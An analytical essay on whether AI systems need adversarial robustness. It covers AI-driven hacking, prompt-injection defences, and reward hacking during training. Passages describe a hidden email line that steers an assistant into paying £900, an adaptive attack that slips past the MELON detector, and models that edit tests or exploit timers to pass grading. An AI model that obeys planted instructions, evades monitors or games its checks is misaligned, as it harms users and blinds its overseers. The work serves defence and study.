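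Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, once in 5 hours 18 minutes for about $50. This implies, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. Those conditions favored the model, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

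Nobody fooled a machine-learning model in this test, but the test is relevant because expert time has been a large part of the cost of a computed attack, and an AI agent can now do some of that work for the price of a hotel room. There are two plausible views of the consequences.

On the first view, model weaknesses get cheaper to exploit. An agent that can navigate an unfamiliar network on its own can probably also read a paper on evasion, rebuild the attack and adapt it to a new target. It can rewrite a planted instruction hundreds of times and test each version. Criminals could then use thousands of published attacks that were previously too much trouble. In the grocer example, this help cuts preparation costs from £1,500 to £200. It saves little on the crude attack, which uses gravy and was already cheap.

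On the second view, AI also makes conventional break-ins easier, and they remain more profitable than attacks on the model. Suppose the fraudster can also take over customers' accounts with stolen passwords and spend their store credit, which is worth £500 to her today. An AI agent raises the value of the computed pattern to £1,500, but the same agent can try passwords all night, which raises the value of the account thefts to £3,000. She still has no reason to exploit the weakness in the image model, even though doing so has become much easier.

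Defenders' observations in 2026 support the second view. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had noticed more AI-assisted attacks since September, at lower cost to the attackers. The attackers mostly used hacking frameworks built for security testers, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, but a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

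When AI models have reached real systems during security tests, they have also in most cases got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

This evidence is biased toward attacks that victims notice, because those are the ones the NCSC learns about. The agency describes the current tools as noisy and easy to detect. A model can be fooled without any conspicuous activity, so the agency's reports would tend to miss it.

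Conventional ways into systems may also become scarcer. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, with AI helping to find them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that the model could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but couldn't break into fully hardened ones. If a company fixes its ordinary security flaws and then gives an AI agent access to its email and payments, the agent could become the easiest way in. Attackers would turn to model weaknesses at such companies first, and would keep stealing data from other firms through conventional means such as forgotten access keys.

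Cheap AI hacking also gives attackers a new reason to exploit models' weakness to jailbreaks, since they usually need one to get past a leading model's safeguards and have it help with a break-in. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try were independent, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average instead of two or three. That is a minor obstacle for someone with many accounts, but a more serious one if the company bans an account after the first few tries. Criminals can avoid these safeguards by using an open model, so the demand for jailbreaks depends partly on how far open models lag behind the leading ones.

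More evidence currently supports the second view. The first would gain support if investigators found attackers who had a working password and still chose to fool the model, or if sellers began to offer prompt injections with the kind of warranty that already comes with packed malware.

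## How much robustness work advanced AI needs

A robust model stays accurate on inputs designed to fool it, but it usually costs more to train and makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Whether robustness is worth these drawbacks depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage each one does. Past incidents give a rough idea of both for spam filters and identity checks, but they are a much poorer guide for advanced AI systems, which may control more money and face pressure from other models as well as from people.

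### The largest accuracy loss worth accepting

Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases and found only one that involved both a criminal and a loss. They also proposed a simple cost model, in which A is the accuracy of an ordinary model, z is the accuracy lost by making the model robust, and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ, and a successful attack costs cₐ.

The ordinary model errs on a share 1 − A of normal inputs and on every attack. The robust model errs on a share 1 − A + z of all inputs, so an attack fools it no more often than a normal input does. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are equally expensive when:

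cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Dividing by cₙ, writing r for cₐ/cₙ and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves:

rp(A − z) = (1 − p)z

The left side is the saving from attacks that no longer work, and the right side is the cost of the extra ordinary mistakes. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

Raff and colleagues' simplified equation omits a factor of z, but the error doesn't affect their worked example in the first row below. All three rows assume an ordinary model that is 95% accurate.

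| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of a successful attack, relative to an ordinary error | Largest accuracy loss worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.95 points |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.0095 points |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8.6 points |

Attacks are equally rare in the last two rows, but the acceptable loss differs by a factor of about 900. Rare attacks can therefore justify a robust model if each one does enough harm. Raff and colleagues accept this and give the example of a loan approved by mistake. An honest borrower may return the money, while a fraudster will have moved it to a country that won't help recover it.

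Suppose a freight company's model approves two million invoices a year. An ordinary mistake costs £10 of staff time, a forged invoice costs £10,000, and 200 of the invoices are forged. A robust version of the model is three percentage points less accurate.

| Yearly cost | Ordinary model (95% accurate) | Robust model (92% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | £1.00 million | £1.60 million |
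| Forged invoices | £2.00 million | £0.16 million |
| Total | £3.00 million | £1.76 million |

The robust model saves £1.24 million a year before training costs. Raff and colleagues estimate that training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one. If the company retrains once a year at 100 times the ordinary cost, the saving covers the extra cost only if the ordinary model costs less than about £12,500 to train.

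### Where the calculation breaks down

The robust model in this calculation is far better than most real ones. Suppose attackers still fool it a share s of the time. The largest acceptable loss then becomes:

z = rp(1 − s) / (1 − p)

If half the forged invoices still get past the robust model, the freight company should give up no more than 5 points of accuracy to use it. If nine in ten get past, the limit is 1 point. The calculation also understates how well the ordinary model would do, because it assumes that every attack works. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers who knew only some details of a model succeeded at most a third of the time. At that rate, the robust model's benefit would be roughly 70% smaller.

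The attack rate isn't fixed either. A forger who gets one invoice approved will send more. If forgeries rise tenfold, to 0.1% of invoices, the formula gives an acceptable loss of 47.5 points, so the company should prefer a robust model that is wrong more than half the time. In practice, it would replace the model with clerks. A robust model might also drive forgers to other companies, which would lower the attack rate and could make it look as if the company had never needed the protection.

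An average cost can also hide rare disasters. Suppose one forgery in 10,000 would lead to a loss of £100 million. That possibility adds £10,000 to the average cost of a forgery, doubling it. At 200 forgeries a year, such a disaster would happen once every 50 years on average, so the company's own records would almost certainly not include one.

### Protecting the system instead of the model

Raff and colleagues recommend that most companies leave the model as it is and change what surrounds it. A company can require a credit card to query the model, or retrain it often enough that an attack stops working soon after someone builds it. It can also digitally sign each piece of training data and its label to expose later tampering. These measures have drawbacks, such as annoying customers, but they don't make the model less accurate.

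They can also change the calculation more than a better model would. If the freight company holds payments to new suppliers until someone has phoned them, a forged invoice might cost £100 instead of £10,000. The largest accuracy loss worth accepting then falls from 8.6 points to less than a tenth of a point.

Raff and colleagues make an exception to the recommendation for governments, banks, and companies whose models other companies build on, such as the leading AI developers. They think robust models are a priority for these organizations. They also expect attacks on the model to eventually become the easiest kind of attack as companies fix other weaknesses, and they advise including robustness in long-term plans.

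For AI agents, the same approach means assuming that someone will fool the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases long ago by fixing the structure of a query before inserting the user's text, so the database can't mistake that text for a command. But natural language has no grammar that separates commands from information. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) concludes that ordinary software outside the model has to keep the two apart.

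Suppose a letting agency's assistant reads tenants' emails and can pay tradespeople. One email contains a hidden line telling the assistant to send £900 to a new account. The line fools the model, which requests the payment. The software around the model has recorded that the account number came from an email, and its rules allow payments only to accounts that staff have entered, so it blocks the payment. The attacker would have to defeat the rules as well as the model.

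Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, a research system that tracks where each piece of data came from, completed 77% of the tasks in a standard set of simulated agent jobs while under attack. The same agent without protection completed 84%. CaMeL blocked every injection it was designed to stop. It also used nearly three times as much input and output text, which raises the cost of each job.

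Another system, Progent, checks every action against a list of what the current task needs. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of injections from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model, and the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack with Progent's rules in mind, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time. An attack designed for a defence should succeed more often than a general one, so this result may mean only that their attack was weak. They tried a single handwritten template and say a stronger, computed attack remains to be tested.

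These designs also depend on correct labels. Most treat whatever the user enters as trustworthy, so a user who pastes in a stranger's message gives it the user's authority. Most are also better at controlling actions than at preventing leaks. An agent that is barred from sending a confidential figure to an outsider might still reveal it indirectly, for example by choosing which of two harmless web pages to open.

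### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Part of the case for protecting the system is that defences inside or next to the model have done badly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the developers had reported near-zero attack success rates, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of known prompts or with general methods not adapted to the defence.

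Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defence. A program proposed prompts, scored how close each came to working, kept the promising ones and used them to write the next batch. Some tests used gradients, and others used a language model that rewrote prompts or learned from the scores. They also ran a contest with more than 500 people.

| Type of defence | Example | Attacks that succeeded |
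|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Marking which text to trust | Above 95%, against as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96%, against 2% for fixed attacks |
| A separate filter | PromptGuard | Above 90% |
| A separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

Attackers can adapt to defences such as MELON, which runs the agent twice, once on the user's task and once with a request to summarise the material it read. If the agent takes the same action both times, an instruction in the material must have caused it, so MELON raises an alarm. The successful attack added a line telling any system that was only summarising to ignore the injected instruction. The agent then followed that instruction in the first run but not in the second, so MELON raised no alarm.

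People did better than the programs. On a selected set of tests, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants together broke every one. In image recognition, by contrast, programs are much better than people at finding small harmful changes. The contestants' success fits the record of jailbreaks, which mostly use pretexts devised by people.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a similar result from a 2025 study, in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight injection defences tested. Defences for agents that browse by looking at pages have had less scrutiny. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes adaptive testing of them as still limited in scope.

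These success rates don't predict how often criminals would get through. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power to find out whether a defence could be broken, however much effort it took. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Most of the planted instructions found on the public web come from a few dozen crude templates, the kind of attack filters handle best. A filter therefore gives a company some protection against these attacks, but not enough to justify giving an agent access to its bank account.

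### Higher stakes and better models

Some people think the historical record understates the need for robustness because agents are gaining permissions. In the cost model, this means r is rising. A low rate of past harm would then partly reflect how little older systems could do.

The main reply is that models are also getting harder to fool, but in the largest public test, more capable models were only slightly more robust. General progress in AI therefore can't be relied on to solve the problem. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, a contest run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and government institutes. In total, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

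The contestants could read the conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, advantages a criminal would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper limit on how vulnerable an agent is to a single message, not a measure of how often attacks happen. But the contest was harder than real life in one respect, because an attack generally counted only if the agent's final answer gave the user no hint of it, while a thief who needs one bank transfer may not care whether the victim finds out afterwards.

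Limiting an agent's permissions would do little to stop some of the contest's attacks. In one, the attacker had to make an agent sorting a user's email mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Marking messages as read is part of that agent's job, so a simple list of permitted actions would allow it. The defence would have to track whether a stranger's email had prompted the action, as CaMeL tries to do, or the model itself would have to resist the attack.

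Attackers succeed much more often when they can make repeated attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. The lower observed rates suggest that some targets were easy to breach and others resisted almost every attempt, so the average success rate describes neither group well.

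The next version, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted attacks much better when coding but was still vulnerable in other work. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even over 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the last figure to 57.1%. A buyer who saw only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of an agent that clicks through websites.

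A model can improve on one prompt injection test and get worse on another, so conflicting reports on newer models can both be right. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objects that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking such attacks, and that Anthropic had put this under a reassuring headline. Anthropic's own summary places Mythos 5 between two earlier models on coding and computer use.

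Repeated tests by outsiders would make such claims easier to check. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan had held its contest six times by August 2026, and a three-week competition with large prizes now targets agent software that customers use.

Even steady improvement in robustness may not offset higher stakes. If the chance that an attempt succeeds falls from 5% to 0.5% while the average loss rises from £100 to £10,000, the expected loss per attempt rises from £5 to £50. However, companies choose what their agents may do. A firm that waits to connect an agent to its payment system keeps its expected loss low without any progress in robustness, but it gives up whatever the agent would have saved.

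### When a training process does the attacking

The argument most specific to advanced AI concerns weaknesses exploited by the model being trained, rather than by criminals. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Sometimes the score comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. For programming tasks, it often comes from automatic tests. If the grader has a flaw, training can teach the model to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking.

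Almost none of the things that have kept crime rates low among human attackers apply to such a process. It makes huge numbers of attempts, gets a score for each one, and can't be deterred by prison or drawn away by paid work. Suppose a model can't solve a certain problem honestly, but one answer in 10,000 happens to trick the grader. If each round of training doubles the odds of a rewarded answer, the trick will make up more than half of all answers after 14 rounds. In the cost model, p starts close to zero and training raises it. How rarely criminals have fooled deployed models is therefore almost no guide to how often models will learn to trick their graders.

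*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a research agenda from the safety non-profit FAR.AI, made this case in detail. Many plans for keeping advanced AI safe use helper models to train or check a main one. If the helpers can be fooled, the main model may learn to satisfy them instead of the people they stand in for. The agenda rates this risk as high where the helper supplies the reward, but low to medium where the main model only imitates human examples, because imitation gives it little incentive to exploit the helper.

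Greater ability may not remove the weakness. The same agenda describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games by steering KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged. Go programs train by playing to win against strong opponents, so they ought to be unusually hard to exploit.

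There is direct evidence that models exploit flawed graders. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains how this happens in programming tasks. A developer copies a public software project, resets it to a point before a bug was fixed, and asks the model to fix the bug. Hidden tests decide whether the model gets the reward. But the copy may contain the project's later history, including the real fix, and a model that finds it can pass without working out the fix itself. Other models have edited the tests or made the program stop early and report success.

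*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, describes cases in which the evaluation group METR found leading models exploiting visible tests, cached answers or the timer that measured their work. It also cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey calls this comparison suggestive because it covers one model family and one test. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward misaligned behaviour.

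Most of these cases don't involve an adversarial weakness, though. A set of automatic tests is ordinary software, so a model that finds the answer in a project's history hasn't fooled another model. Deleting the history fixes the leak without any research on robust neural networks. The argument for robustness applies to graders that are models, which developers need for work that no automatic test can judge, such as legal advice or a research plan. Nasr and colleagues warn that these graders are vulnerable to adversarial examples and reward hacking, like any other model.

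There is also a serious argument that learned graders needn't be very robust. A reward model doesn't have to judge every possible answer correctly, only the answers that the model in training currently gives. If people keep checking fresh answers and correcting the reward model, they can close each loophole soon after training finds it. Developers can also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

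training target = average score − β × distance from the starting model

A large β keeps the model close to familiar behaviour, where the grader is most reliable, but also limits how much the model can learn. On this view, a weak grader mainly means more human checking. A developer would have a commercial reason to pay for that checking, since a model that exploits its grader's mistakes does worse work for customers.

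How far this holds depends on how fast people can supply corrections and whether they can recognise a bad answer. In an early experiment, a simulated robot learned to position its hand so that it looked to human raters as if it were grasping an object when it wasn't. Customers will notice if a program crashes, but they may not notice if a 200-page safety analysis is persuasive but wrong. Developers would most like to hand over that kind of work to advanced AI.

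### Twelve years of research and the protection it bought

FAR.AI's agenda gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before AI transforms the economy, 45% that they would solve it afterwards and 35% that they never would. "Solved" meant only that nobody could exploit AI systems in practice to cause a catastrophe. The agenda didn't conclude that funders should put most of their money into robustness. Many people were already working on it and making modest progress, so the agenda preferred training methods that still work when a helper model has flaws. A later FAR.AI article, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), gives robustness a more central place, calling it necessary, though not sufficient, wherever AI faces adversaries. The article also expects robustness to reduce reward hacking.

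The 2023 agenda is pessimistic because of the image-recognition results it reviews. DensePure, then the leading method with a mathematical guarantee, classified 84% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 91% for the best model of any kind. Under changes too small for a person to see, its guaranteed accuracy was 54.6%, lower than the accuracy of an undefended 2012 model on unaltered pictures. DensePure's seven-point loss on ordinary photographs equals CaMeL's seven-point loss in completed tasks, although the two tests measure different things. With that loss, CaMeL protected users from every injection within its scope, while DensePure offered only a partial guarantee against tiny changes that few real attackers need.

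Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that language models have made robustness even harder to study. Researchers working on image models could agree on what counted as a mistake and how much an attacker could change the image, but a "harmful" answer has no exact definition, and an attacker can write anything to a language model. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack worked, and that judge can be wrong or be fooled. Companies also update their models without notice, so earlier results may be impossible to reproduce.

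Newer models are harder to attack on average, but a determined attacker can still get harmful output from most of them. Whether average or worst-case robustness matters more depends on the attacker. A shop whose AI assistant occasionally encounters a planted instruction benefits from better average robustness. Worst-case robustness matters much more for an AI grader used in training, because the training process will try millions of answers against it.

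Rando and colleagues also consider two counterarguments. Progress may look slow because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, and layers of imperfect protection might reduce the risk enough in practice. They agree that such layers have protected users, but object that complicated and secret defences are hard for outsiders to test. The coding results for Claude Opus 4.6, which came a year after they first made their argument, count somewhat against it because hundreds of attempts in a narrow setting failed, but the computer-use results from the same tests support it.

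### What each position would fund

| Position | What it would fund first | What it would fund less |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the system and leave the model | Limits on agents' permissions, records of where data came from, adaptive tests of both | Robust models for ordinary companies |
| Past frequency misleads because stakes are rising | Public attack contests, training against injection, protection for agents that handle money or private data | Waiting for incidents before acting |
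| The pressure comes from training | Checking training tasks for leaks, graders that withstand optimisation, methods that tolerate a flawed grader | Defences against stickers and patterned glasses |
| Robustness research yields little for its cost | Small, exactly defined problems, and attacks on real products where the harm is clear | New defences tested only on fixed lists of prompts |

The rows overlap only on adaptive testing, which is useful on all four views because each depends on knowing whether a defence works against someone who has studied it. It is also fairly cheap. The contest that produced 272,000 attempts had a prize pool of $40,000, though the organisers' time and computing would have added to the cost.

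Money for the first row can't replace money for the third. Limiting an agent's permissions protects a mailbox if the agent is fooled, but it doesn't protect a reward model, which only produces scores for training. Improving a reward model also won't stop an email from hijacking an assistant. For a company that sells agents today, the evidence best supports spending on permissions first, since CaMeL and Progent sharply reduced successful attacks in tests, though few people have yet attacked them with much effort. A developer training advanced models could start by fixing leaks in its programming tasks, which requires no new science. Learned graders for work that people struggle to check are a harder problem, and they are the strongest case for new robustness research.
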